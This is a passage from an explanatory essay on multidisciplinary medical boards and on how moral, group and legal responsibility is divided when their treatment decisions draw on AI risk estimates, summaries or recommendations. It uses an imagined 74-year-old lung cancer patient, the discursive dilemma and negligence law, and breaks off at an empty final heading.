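# Multidisciplinary boards and accountability for AI-assisted medical decisions

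## What are multidisciplinary boards, and how does AI reach them?

A multidisciplinary board is a standing panel of people from several professions who discuss a patient's case and recommend, or decide, what to do. Hospitals use boards for choices that a single specialist is badly placed to make, such as whether to cut out a tumour or irradiate it, whether a frail patient with a failing heart valve can withstand open surgery, or who goes on the waiting list for a liver. Tumour boards have made such decisions about cancer since the 1950s, according to *Impact of Hierarchy on Multidisciplinary Heart-Team Recommendations*. Heart teams date from early trials of bypass surgery, in which a group of specialists chose which patients could take part.

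Boards have long worked from scans, laboratory reports and their members' experience. Some now also receive AI output, which here means anything an AI system gives the board: a probability, a ranking of options, a summary of the case or a written recommendation. If the patient then comes to harm, somebody has to answer for the decision. It isn't obvious that a committee can do that, or what it would be answering for if software supplied part of the reasoning.

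### Four kinds of board

The tumour board, which British hospitals call a multidisciplinary team meeting, is probably the most familiar kind. Its members usually meet every week to discuss each patient's diagnosis, stage (how far the cancer has spread) and treatment. Most boards specialise in one part of the body, such as the breast or the chest. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026), a review by thoracic surgeons in São Paulo, lists the usual core members as a surgeon, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist, supported by nurses, nutritionists, psychologists, pharmacists and geneticists. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* reports that, under British rules, a meeting cannot begin until six groups are present: cancer nurse specialists, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists,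 histopathologists (who examine the tissue) and an administrative coordinator.

These lists include neither an ethicist nor a patient representative, meaning a lay member who speaks for patients in general rather than the patient being discussed. Both are also missing from the core and extended membership in *Multisocietal European consensus on the terminology, diagnosis, and management of patients*, which deals with bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, and from the more than a dozen eligible professions listed in *Virtual Clinical and Precision Medicine Tumor Boards*. The US National Cancer Institute's definition, quoted in *Involvement of radiologists in oncologic multidisciplinary team meetings*, mentions only "a number of doctors who are experts in different specialties". Such lists describe who should attend rather than who does, so some boards may well have an ethicist whom no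 list mentions. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care*, a review of earlier reviews, includes one model of the tumour board with room for non-medical support members. Still, having an ethicist on a tumour board seems to be the exception.

A heart team does similar work for heart disease, and it often has to decide which of two specialists should treat the patient. A surgeon can bypass blocked coronary arteries, or an interventional cardiologist can open them from inside with a catheter. A narrowed aortic valve can also be treated either by opening the chest or by going in through a blood vessel. *Mitral Regurgitation in Contemporary Practice* describes each member's role in treating a different valve: the clinical cardiologist follows symptoms and the likely course of the disease, the imaging specialist describes the anatomy, the interventional cardiologist judges whether a catheter procedure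 is feasible, and the surgeon judges the chance of a repair and the risk of operating. Geriatricians, kidney specialists and palliative care physicians join when the patient's other illnesses require it.

Heart teams choose among more options than surgery and catheter treatment. In *Implementation of an integrated care pathway for severe aortic stenosis*, which covers 988 patients with a narrowed aortic valve, the heart team at its first meeting recommended surgical replacement for 43% and catheter replacement for 45%. It requested more tests for 6.4%, advised conservative management for 3.8% who formally qualified for an intervention, and ruled out intervention for 1.5%.

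According to *Comparison of Heart Team vs Interventional Cardiologist Recommendations*, US guidelines give their strongest class of recommendation to heart teams for complex coronary disease, though mainly on the basis of consensus opinion. The term "heart team" is still loosely defined. In *Heart Team*, Grapsa, Argulian and colleagues (2026) complain that practice varies even between hospitals in the same region, that many discussions are informal and poorly recorded, and that hospitals rarely audit the quality of the decisions.

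Transplant selection committees have more power over the patient than tumour boards or heart teams do, because they control access to scarce organs. *Who gets a lung transplant?* (Lewandowski and Skillings, 2016) describes three outcomes. The committee puts the patient on the waiting list, defers the case until some medical or social problem is resolved, or turns the patient down. Some programmes vote or look for consensus, and others leave the decision to a physician. Most of the people who evaluated the patient also sit on the committee. For a lung transplant, they would likely include a lung physician, a surgeon, nurses, a dietician, a pharmacist, a social worker, a psychologist or psychiatrist and a financial coordinator. The transplant conference in *Frequent Follow-Up of Delisted Liver Transplant Candidates Is Necessary*, a study of German liver centres, was much smaller, with a surgeon,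 a liver specialist, an anaesthetist or intensive care doctor, and a psychiatrist.

American law regulates this kind of board in some detail. CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, requires transplant programmes to have written selection criteria, to evaluate patients' psychological and social situation before listing them wherever possible, and to record which criteria they applied. If they list a patient who does not meet the criteria, they must justify this in the medical record. Patients can ask for a copy of the criteria. The American Society of Transplantation's *Statement on Candidate Selection for Transplantation* (2023) describes the decisions as joint. In practice, a single profession can still hold something close to a veto. In a survey of heart transplant programmes cited by Lewandowski and Skillings, 92% of the American programmes would not list a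 patient unless a social worker, psychologist or psychiatrist considered that patient suitable.

Kim, Lee and Diwan (2025), in *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees*, contrast the decision to list a patient for transplant with what happens after listing. Much of the later process already follows formulas. For example, a severity score sets the priority of liver patients. The listing decision is made by people, and committee members weigh factors such as family support and a candidate's willingness to stick to treatment according to their own backgrounds and beliefs. An algorithm that helped choose candidates would therefore bring calculation into a decision that had been left to human judgment.

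Clinical ethics committees handle cases where the medical facts may be clear but people disagree about what is right. American hospitals began to set them up after 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court's ruling in the Karen Ann Quinlan case directed hospitals to form committees to resolve ethically complicated cases before they reached the courts. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, which tells this history, lists the traditional members as physicians, nurses, social workers and chaplains, along with some theologians, lawyers and philosophers. In *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*, a survey of British committees found lay members on 72% of those that responded, but patients and families had less access to case consultations than staff did.

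An ethics committee normally advises, and the full committee may not meet until after the advice has been given. *Clinical ethics consultations* describes one arrangement in which the chair reads the patient's chart within 24 hours, interviews the patient, the family and the staff, suggests a way forward to the doctor who asked for help, and writes recommendations in the chart. The full committee reviews the consultation later, at a scheduled meeting.

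A panel of clinicians, ethicists and patient representatives that jointly decides about treatment is therefore partly a proposal, because these groups mostly meet separately.

### One case through a tumour board

An imaginary patient, a man of 74, has a small lung tumour, poor lung function and a past heart attack. A surgeon could remove the tumour, or a radiation oncologist could treat it with stereotactic radiotherapy, which delivers a few high, tightly aimed doses of radiation.

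His chest physician has the scans and refers him to the board. In at least some hospitals, this referral is already a choice. In *The lung cancer pathway*, doctors took a case to the board when its complexity or the treatment decision called for it, while the European consensus on bowel cancer with liver metastases recommends that a specialist board review every such patient. The coordinator then puts the man on the agenda and makes sure his files are ready for the meeting.

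At the meeting somebody presents him. The endocrine tumour board at Careggi University Hospital in Florence, according to *Use and utility of endocrine multidisciplinary tumour board*, gives this job to a "host", a doctor who presents their own patients while the others look at the scans on two large screens. The host may be the only person present who has met the man. (There is a format in which all the members examine the patient as well, but only one of the five reviews in *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* mentions it.)

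The board then discusses the case. The radiologist describes the stage, the pathologist reports on the tissue, the surgeon thinks the man would survive an operation, and the radiation oncologist is less sure. Not everyone with a view will voice it. In a Brazilian survey that the São Paulo surgeons cite, 21.1% of physicians and 32.7% of non-physicians said they felt hesitant to speak up at tumour boards. Suppose the board chooses surgery. In a British hospital, the coordinator, who sits at the computer throughout, enters the decision in the man's electronic record.

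The man has heard none of this discussion. Patients don't normally attend these meetings, and some find that hard to bear. One patient on a transplant list, in *I am in other people's hands as regards my health*, said of the meetings about him: "I don't understand what goes on at those meetings." The responsible clinician has to explain the discussion in plain language and, as Grapsa and colleagues insist, cover the alternatives as well as the consensus. Patients can refuse what the board recommends. Of the 988 people with a narrowed aortic valve, 32 refused the intervention that the heart team first proposed, and their plans changed.

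If the patient consents, a named surgeon operates. The board's recommendation doesn't remove her own professional duties, but in practice she may have little freedom to depart from it. In a cohort study cited in the São Paulo review, doctors followed 97% of the recommendations made by one weekly thoracic board. Adherence varies elsewhere, according to the same review, but at a board like that one a recommendation is very close to a decision.

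### Where AI can enter

Software can affect this man's case before anyone on the board has heard of him, by helping to choose which cases the board discusses. *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging* (Tordjman, Bolger and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for advanced cervical cancer that assigned each patient a stage, flagged discrepancies between diagnostic methods, and picked out the most complex cases for fuller discussion. This is attractive for an overloaded board, but if such a system marks the man's case as routine, it may get two minutes of discussion or none at all.

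AI can also reach the board through the summary of the patient's record. Cancer patients accumulate years of notes, which a language model (a system that generates text) can condense into a page. Tordjman and colleagues say that extracting the relevant facts from such long histories is among the main difficulties for these models, which also sometimes make things up. If a summary left out an old heart attack, the discussion would lean towards surgery, and nobody would notice the omission unless the host remembered it.

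Risk estimates predate the current wave of AI. Heart surgeons already use statistical scores to estimate the chance that a patient will die after an operation, and machine-learning models now produce the same kind of number. One good reason to want these estimates is that statistical models outperformed the heart team's own estimates in a comparison cited by *Futility in TAVI*, a review about patients too ill to benefit from a catheter valve.

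Finally, the system can propose a treatment. In early tests, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 could list options for head and neck cancer but sometimes suggested treatments outside the guidelines. Those models are obsolete, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what current ones would do. But current models still give the board a finished recommendation to accept or dispute.

AI is usually said only to support clinical judgment, and both the São Paulo surgeons and Tordjman and colleagues want to keep it in that role. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, argue that this label settles very little. They care about decision influence, which is how far the output actually shapes the options the team considers and chooses, whatever its official status. By that test, a treatment proposal may not be the most influential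 output, because members can see it on the screen and disagree with it, which they can't do with a case that never reached the agenda or a fact that never reached the summary.

### Two bodies that are easy to confuse

Hospitals that use such systems also need a tool review committee, which approves, monitors and withdraws AI systems but does not decide about individual patients. It also runs checks that no board could carry out between two cases, such as testing a model on the hospital's own patients. The same surgeon might sit on both the committee and a board, which adds to the confusion between them.

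The tool review committee decides whether the hospital may use a given risk model at all, and the board decides whether the model's risk estimate should count in the case of the man with the lung tumour. The board has to make that decision even when the model is approved, because a model that works well for most patients can be wrong about a 74-year-old with his particular combination of illnesses.

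### What it means to answer for a decision

Leivaditis and colleagues write that when a surgical decision involving AI goes wrong, the question of who is responsible has "no credible one-person answer". The question is difficult partly because it conflates accountability, moral responsibility and liability. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

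Suppose the board had advised the man against surgery because a risk model put his chance of dying at 20%. The real figure was nearer 5%, but a software update had garbled one of the model's inputs, and nothing on the screen showed the error. He has radiotherapy, and the cancer comes back. The board is accountable because it owes him an explanation of what it relied on and why. But it would be unfair to blame the members if they asked sensible questions about the number and got reassuring answers. Compensation, if the law grants any, might have to come from the manufacturer or the hospital.

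In a different version of the story, the surgeon noticed that 20% looked far too high but said nothing because the meeting was running late, and the radiotherapy happened to work. She deserves some blame. But the man came to no harm, so nobody owes him compensation, and probably nobody will ever ask her to explain herself.

Two questions remain about any board that works with AI. Can the board answer for the decision in each of these senses, and how much weight should it give the AI output? The questions are hard to separate, because a board that simply adopted the output could say very little when the patient asked for its reasons.

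## Can a group bear moral responsibility for an AI-supported decision?

A doctor who signs a treatment order based partly on an AI output takes responsibility for advice from a system that she did not design and usually cannot inspect. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed staff at an NHS trust in the English West Midlands. One doctor asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers" if the advice was wrong.

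A board could help the doctor, because the decision would belong to a group that knows more than she does and she would no longer have to answer for it alone. But it would solve only some of the problems with her position.

### What the lone doctor signs for

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as described takes over responsibility for the results. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

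Learning machines derive their behaviour from data instead of written instructions, and some keep changing while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what they will do. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, meaning that no person had enough control and knowledge to be fairly blamed for a harm.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsy cells. Its builders designed it to miss a cancer very rarely, which meant accepting more false alarms, and a healthy person who gets a false alarm may find that nobody did anything wrong. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and answer for it, but he rejects this because the program was meant for places that have no expert. A tumour board does have a pathologist, so if an expert's check were enough, boards would have no responsibility gap.

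Matthias gives a second reason why supervision can fail, which does apply to boards: nobody can properly supervise a machine that has better information than the supervisor. His worry about machines that keep learning during use is less pressing in hospitals, where developers often freeze a model before release and change it only through updates, so staff can at least test the version they will use.

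Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, build their argument on a conflict in what hospitals expect of clinicians. A hospital buys an AI system because it can find things that clinicians can't, yet expects the clinician to notice when the system is wrong. She is at fault if she follows a bad recommendation or ignores a good one, and she may have no way to tell them apart. Smith and colleagues think this also holds, perhaps to a lesser extent, for systems that give only probabilities.

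They conclude that developers should share the responsibility. They use two conditions from earlier work by Fuscaldo for blaming someone for a consequence: the person acted voluntarily, and the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. Developers meet both. They choose to sell software to hospitals, and although they may be unable to foresee any particular error, they can foresee that there will be errors and that clinicians will unwittingly act on some of them. A warning to double-check every output doesn't remove the developer's responsibility, because it is just as foreseeable that clinicians will miss some errors when they check.

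The clinician may be less free to refuse an AI tool than she appears. Smith and colleagues imagine one that a national body has endorsed, the hospital has paid for, her insurer expects her to use and the patient has requested. She could still leave it switched off, but that would take some courage. They object to blaming her for errors she could not reasonably have caught, though they don't excuse her for following an obviously dangerous recommendation.

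Putting all the blame on her makes her what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), called a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. Elish observed that after accidents with highly automated systems, blaming the nearest human operator, who had limited control, can protect the technology's reputation instead. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Smith and colleagues see the same pattern in an IBM consultant's remark that Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments, made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. The remark implies that if a recommendation hurt someone, the decision was the doctor's.

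Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Hospitals have the same problem. In the earlier story of the garbled risk estimate, an engineer wrote the faulty software update, somebody at the hospital installed it, the tool review committee didn't retest the model, and the board accepted the number. Each of them had some control, but it is hard to work out how much of the harm each is responsible for.

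A board can ease the doctor's isolation and may be better than she is at catching errors. But it worsens the problem of many hands, because it involves perhaps ten more people in the decision.

Thompson rejected the natural defence of boards, which is that the group as a whole is responsible. He thought that blaming either the group collectively or whoever is at the top of the hierarchy distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether she acted willingly.

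### When a group counts as responsible

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge the options. And it must have the control needed to choose between them. We require much the same of a person before we blame her, and List and Pettit see no condition here that only an individual human could meet.

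To bear moral responsibility, a group must first be an agent. It needs some way of forming views, keeping them reasonably consistent from one meeting to the next, and acting on them. A company can usually do this, unlike a queue at a bus stop.

There can be reason to hold a group responsible even when its members can be blamed. Pettit has used the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it. In a case like this, each individual's lapse may be small or partly excusable, so blaming only individuals would assign too little blame for the deaths. Holding the company responsible as well accounts for the rest and gives the company a reason to change how it works.

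A board nearly always meets the first condition. When it chooses between surgery and radiotherapy for a man who may not survive an operation, it decides how much danger he should be advised to accept. A transplant committee decides who gets a chance to live. The exception is a case that software has kept off the agenda. The board has then made no choice about the patient's treatment, though it may have made an earlier, less visible choice to let software select its cases.

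The second condition, judging the evidence, is harder. Smith and colleagues point out that a doctor can ask a colleague to explain their advice and can argue with it, which she can't do with an opaque system. A board gives her more colleagues to ask. They can also check the output against what they know, which sometimes matters a great deal. Smith and colleagues retell the case of a model, never used on patients, that predicted who would die of pneumonia. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthmatics in the data did have a lower risk, because hospitals sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A clinician who trusted the model might have sent such a patient home.

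A lung physician would probably object immediately if a patient with asthma and pneumonia were labelled low risk, but that was an obvious error about a familiar disease. If the error is subtle and the model's output comes without an explanation, ten people are no better able than one to work out how the model produced it.

Whether a board can judge the evidence therefore depends on whether its members have to follow the model's reasoning. If they do, most boards will fail with most modern systems. Smith and colleagues doubt that better explanations will help, because a full account of a complex system would be too long for anyone to absorb. Mishra rejects the requirement in his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, arguing that clinicians can rely on opaque models, share decisions with patients and remain accountable without explanations of the model's reasoning. He also warns that insisting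 on models simple enough to understand could reduce accuracy, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute this.

Mishra's standard seems more reasonable. Anaesthetists use drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because they know from experience how patients respond, and a rule against relying on anything unexplained would forbid much of ordinary medicine. But a board can weigh an unexplained risk estimate only if it knows how often the model has been right about similar patients. It therefore needs the results of external validation, which tests a model on patients from places or periods other than those it was built on. A board that has only the model's estimate doesn't meet the condition, even if its members are eminent.

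Boards differ most on the third condition, control. Transplant committees have the most, because they control the waiting list. A tumour board only makes recommendations, but where doctors nearly always follow them, the board has most of the control. An ethics committee that only advises has much less.

A board can lose control over a decision when AI is introduced. A cardiologist interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) imagined a directive that required one course of action for scores above six and another for scores below six. He thought this would tie the cardiologist's hands and that the cardiologist would then no longer be responsible. The same applies to a board whose hospital tells it to follow the score. Another board might be free to disagree with the output but never have the time to do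 so. Its members remain partly responsible because they could still have decided otherwise, but some of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave them too little time for each patient.

By these tests, a transplant committee with stable membership, written criteria and real power over the waiting list most easily qualifies as an agent. The informal, poorly recorded heart teams that Grapsa and colleagues criticize barely qualify. Even a board that passes every test is responsible only for its own part in the decision, and the developer remains responsible for its share.

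### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A board can meet all three conditions and still be unable to give a coherent reason for its decision, even if every member has reasoned well.

Suppose this time that the man with the lung tumour has already had his operation. The surgeon removed the whole tumour, and doctors would not normally offer him further treatment. But a model that analyses images of the removed tissue predicts a high risk that the cancer will come back. Chemotherapy might reduce that risk, but it carries some danger for a man of 74 with a damaged heart. The board agrees that chemotherapy is justified only if the model is valid for a patient like him and the benefit of treatment at that level of risk exceeds the harm.

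Three members vote.

| Member | Is the model valid for this patient? | Does the benefit exceed the risk? | Give chemotherapy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

B trusts the estimate but thinks chemotherapy is too dangerous for this man. C thinks chemotherapy would be worth it if the estimate were right, but doesn't believe the estimate. Both are consistent, but the board as a whole is not, because it accepts both reasons for treatment, agrees that together they are sufficient, and still votes against treatment. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

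If the board goes by its votes on the reasons, the man gets chemotherapy. The board can justify this clearly, since a majority supports each step. But it would be giving a dangerous drug to a man when two of its three members think he shouldn't have it.

If the board follows its vote on the conclusion, he is spared the chemotherapy, but the board has no shared reason to give him when he asks why. It can't say that the model was unreliable in his case or that the treatment was too risky, because most members disagree with each claim. It can truthfully say only that two members opposed treatment for different reasons, each of which the majority rejected. He might well accept that, but it only describes how the members voted.

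The board has to settle which method it uses before it votes. If it waits until it has seen the table, choosing the method is the same as choosing the outcome, and any reasons it gives afterwards play no part in the decision. But members can exploit a method announced in advance. If B knows that the votes on the reasons will decide, he can pretend to doubt the model. The vote on validity then fails by 2 to 1, and B gets the result he wanted.

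If three members answered both questions independently and were as likely to say yes as no, the conflict would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. If each had a two-thirds chance of saying yes to each question, it would occur about 13% of the time. Real members listen to each other, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the problem matters in practice. An AI output creates another way for the conflict to arise, because the members have to decide whether to believe the output as well as what to do about it.

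Boards that decide by consensus, without a vote, can still run into this problem. The person summing up might say "we trust the model and the benefit is there" or "most of us would rather not treat", and both could be accurate summaries of the same discussion.

List and Pettit conclude from examples like this that a group can't always stay consistent if the majority decides each connected question separately. Sometimes the group has to adopt a position that most of its members reject, which is a large part of why List and Pettit treat it as an agent distinct from its members. They also describe a practical procedure in which members vote provisionally, look for conflicts and reopen the discussion if they find one. This would suit the man's case well. The table shows that C's doubt about the model is worth pursuing, and someone could check how the model has performed in men over 70 before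 the board decides whether to give him chemotherapy.

It seems best for a board that must explain itself to patients to vote on the reasons first, then stop if most members are unhappy with the conclusion those reasons support. A board might sensibly vote on the conclusion instead when the treatment is dangerous and delay does no harm. It should then tell the patient about the split and not invent a shared reason.

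### Does everyone's responsibility become nobody's?

The most serious objection to sharing responsibility is that a group may in theory qualify as a responsible agent while all its members feel that the decision was somebody else's. This objection has more than one version.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same thing. If two people push a stranger off a bridge, each of them is a murderer. The crudest view of shared blame, which treats it as a fixed quantity so that each of ten board members carries a tenth, is therefore mistaken.

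A better argument for group responsibility starts from the votes. Suppose nine members vote 7 to 2 for a treatment that kills the patient. Each of the seven can truthfully say that her vote changed nothing, because the treatment would have won 6 to 3 if she had voted against it. If people are to blame only for outcomes they could have changed by acting differently, none of the seven is to blame for the death. List and Pettit can rightly say that the board is to blame, but a board can't feel ashamed or lose a medical licence, and its members may be quite content to let it take the blame for them.

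AI makes it easier for a board's members to evade responsibility, because they can blame each other, the committee that approved the tool, or the company that made it. Smith and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals and developers to share responsibility under criteria agreed before anyone uses the system, perhaps with a common insurance pool to pay patients. They leave each party's share to be worked out after each incident. Drogt and colleagues note that few authors have explained how to divide responsibility between clinicians and technologists, and that any division would also have to cover many other parties, including software suppliers, hospitals and even the people whose data went into the system.

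The best reply to the objection is that a board can share a decision and still keep track of who did what, if a named person signs it and the board records its reasons and any dissent.

The signatory has to explain the decision to the patient and to anyone who later investigates it. She vouches that the board asked whether the model suited this patient, that the stated reasons are the ones a majority accepted, and that the record is complete. She need not have voted with the majority. Without some care, she will become the moral crumple zone that the board was supposed to abolish. To prevent this, the record has to show where the AI output came from and who told the board that it was reliable, and her signature should make her responsible for explaining the decision without making her solely to blame for it.

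If a board has to record its reasons, it can't defend a decision just by saying that its members agreed. The record also makes the discursive dilemma visible, because somebody will notice when the reasons support treatment but the board decided against it.

Recording dissent preserves individual responsibility within the group. A record makes it possible to answer Thompson's questions about what each person caused and whether she did it willingly. A member who objected in writing bears less responsibility than one who voted yes. If the chair had asked each member for objections and written down the answers, the surgeon who kept her doubts about a risk estimate to herself would have faced a deliberately uncomfortable choice between speaking and putting her name to something she doubted.

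Providing a space for dissent won't always work. The Brazilian survey found that some members hesitate to speak up at all, and a blank space will not change that. Members may also learn to file routine objections to protect themselves, in which case an investigator can learn very little from the record. Somebody also has to read the records. An administrator told Nouis and colleagues that the hospital logged every AI recommendation and whether staff followed or overrode it, but clinicians at the same trust worried that such logs did not feed into its process for investigating serious incidents.

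With these practices in place, Thompson and List and Pettit disagree less than they seem to. The board can answer for the decision, and each member for what she contributed or held back. The objection does hold for boards that keep no such record, where sharing responsibility could easily leave no one answerable.

### Whom do staff and patients hold responsible?

In interview studies, people mostly expect a clinician to be accountable for a decision made with AI support, but such studies can't establish who is morally responsible.

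Of the 40 people whom Nouis and colleagues interviewed, 28 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought that accountability should be partly shared with developers or the wider institution. These figures add up to 51, so at least 11 people must have held both views, which are compatible if "primary" doesn't mean "sole". The counts should be read cautiously because the 40 included six developers and six administrators, the tools they had in mind ranged from diagnosis to bed management, and the summary table describes the second view differently, as sharing between clinicians and the AI itself.

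Opinion was more one-sided in the Dutch interviews. Drogt and colleagues asked 11 cardiologists and trainees and 20 patients about an algorithm that uses health records to rule out coronary artery disease. Ten of the doctors and 11 of the patients said the clinician should remain fully responsible, though some of the cardiologists were uneasy about answering for a system that was neither transparent nor free of error. Four patients wanted to divide responsibility, with the developer answering for the algorithm's result and the doctor for how she used it. One patient thought the developer should be fully responsible, and another thought the system itself should be. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots had made AI familiar to most people, and opinions may have changed since.

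In Liège, Belgium, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer and then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Of the 28 men who were unsure about AI in their own diagnosis or didn't want it, nearly half rated accountability as a high concern. In the interviews, patients consistently wanted one identifiable human to be responsible. "Responsibility must not be left unclear," one of them said. "There has to be a physician behind it."

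The physicians in Liège accepted, with some resentment, that they would have to answer for tools whose design they did not control. One radiologist said it would be better if the developers took responsibility, and that a system was "not worth the money" if he still had to supervise everything and carry the responsibility.

These findings are weak evidence against boards. The men in Liège asked for a physician rather than a committee, but the interviewers had asked whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the developer or both, and did not offer a board as an option. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their framing of responsibility may partly explain why the answers centred on physicians.

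The patients were more willing to forgive a physician's error than an AI's. Koshmanova and colleagues connect this with the physician being an identifiable person who can explain what happened. This is mainly a demand for accountability, which a board can meet by having a named signatory. The signatory should probably be the doctor who presented the man's case, because she may be the only board member he has met.

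## Who is legally liable when a board follows or rejects an algorithm?

The patients in Liège wanted one identifiable physician to answer for a decision, and negligence law also begins with individuals. Howard, Zhong and Scott (2018), in *Are multidisciplinary teams a legal shield or just a clinical comfort blanket?*, point out that a British multidisciplinary team has no legal identity, unlike a company or a statutory body. Anyone seeking compensation for a board's bad advice therefore has to claim against particular doctors or the hospital.

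Lawyers have few precedents for negligence claims against multidisciplinary boards. Evans, Zorbas and colleagues (2008), in *Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care*, knew of no case in Australia or abroad of a patient suing a team for negligence. Studdert (2008), in *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?*, a commentary on their article, thought such a case would eventually come. Ten years later, Howard and colleagues still found very little, and *Medicolegal Considerations in Multidisciplinary Cancer Care* (2020) again described the precedents as limited. Most of what lawyers say about boards is therefore a prediction from general negligence law, and AI makes the prediction harder.

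### How negligence law treats a board's members

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury.

The duty may seem doubtful when the doctor has never met the patient, as is normal at a tumour board. In 2007, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal facilitated a workshop where Australian doctors, lawyers, ethicists and consumer groups tried to settle this and similar questions. Evans and colleagues report that the participants agreed that anyone who contributes to a treatment recommendation has a formal relationship with the patient. This includes an oncologist who comments on chemotherapy that a colleague is managing at another hospital. Studdert compares board members with doctors who practise telemedicine or supervise trainees from a distance, who may also owe legal duties.

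A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same position. For a board member, Studdert takes this to mean what her professional peers would have done on the same board with the same information. A member answers only for advice within her own field. In an example from Howard and colleagues, a cardiologist at a meeting about bypass surgery would not be responsible for the surgical approach that the surgeons agreed on. In the case of the 74-year-old man with a lung tumour, the surgeon would answer for her opinion that he could survive an operation. The pathologist would answer for the report on the tissue, but attending the meeting would not make the pathologist liable for the surgeon's mistake.

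Staying silent doesn't reliably protect a board member, though, because according to Howard and colleagues, a member can owe a duty of care without saying anything. The Australian workshop exempted people who attend only as observers, but a lung surgeon who sits silently through a discussion of lung surgery would have trouble claiming to be one. The workshop also recommended recording the name and discipline of everyone who contributed to each decision. Studdert advises board members to "Speak up!" and to say when they have too little information for an informed opinion.

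Members cannot rely on the vote either. Studdert, citing a 2006 article by Sidhom and Poulsen on the legal implications of group decisions in cancer care, warns against treating the meeting as a democracy. If a surgeon believes an operation is too dangerous but performs it after three oncologists outvote her, the vote will do little to protect her from liability.

A recorded dissent probably helps the dissenting member, because it shows that she gave different advice. If hers was the competent advice, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Still, Studdert listed the legal position of members who opposed the chosen treatment as one of the questions nobody could yet answer. Participants in the Australian workshop wanted boards to record dissenting views in the treatment plan and tell the patient about them. Howard and colleagues go further and argue that the patient's consent is invalid if nobody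 has explained the disagreement to him.

Many doctors seem unaware that they can be individually liable for a board's decisions. In a survey of 136 doctors who attended 18 cancer meetings at four Australian hospitals, only 48% believed that they were individually liable for the meeting's decisions. The figure was 58% for meetings that the patient attended and 37% for those where the patient was only discussed. Although 85% had at some time disagreed with a final decision in an important way, 71% did not formally dissent on those occasions.

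Agreement among board members gives them some legal protection. In English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did, and Howard and colleagues observe that a patient will find it harder to call the decision of a ten-member team defective than that of a single clinician. But since the House of Lords decided *Bolitho* in 1997, an English judge can reject medical opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, however many doctors share it. A team that gives no reasons for its decision may therefore be less protected than a single clinician who does.

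The protection also depends on what the board knew. The Australian workshop made the treating clinician responsible for presenting complete and accurate information, and Evans and colleagues thought that most claims would come from wrong information given to the board before the discussion or a plan communicated wrongly afterwards. They wrote this long before language models began to summarise patients' records. If the host now presents an AI summary that omits the man's old heart attack, she would be responsible for the omission under the workshop's rule, even if she used the summary because she had no time to read hundreds of pages of notes.

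The treating doctor may depart from the board's plan. Howard and colleagues advise her to record her reasons and, if the change is significant, preferably to take the case back to the board. Decisions about her licence are separate from claims for compensation. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, does not hold them accountable for colleagues' decisions, but it can review the treating doctor's own actions whatever the board recommended.

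A hospital can also be at fault for having no board. Studdert thought in 2008 that discussion by a multidisciplinary team had probably become the standard of care for breast cancer in at least some Australian settings. A patient might therefore sue a hospital that could have set up a team but didn't, though she would struggle to prove that a team would have changed her outcome. Howard and colleagues say that failure to use a team early was one of the main causes of successful claims in vascular surgery. They place these claims in the United States, but the study they cite is about Britain's National Health Service.

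### When a committee's agreement does change liability

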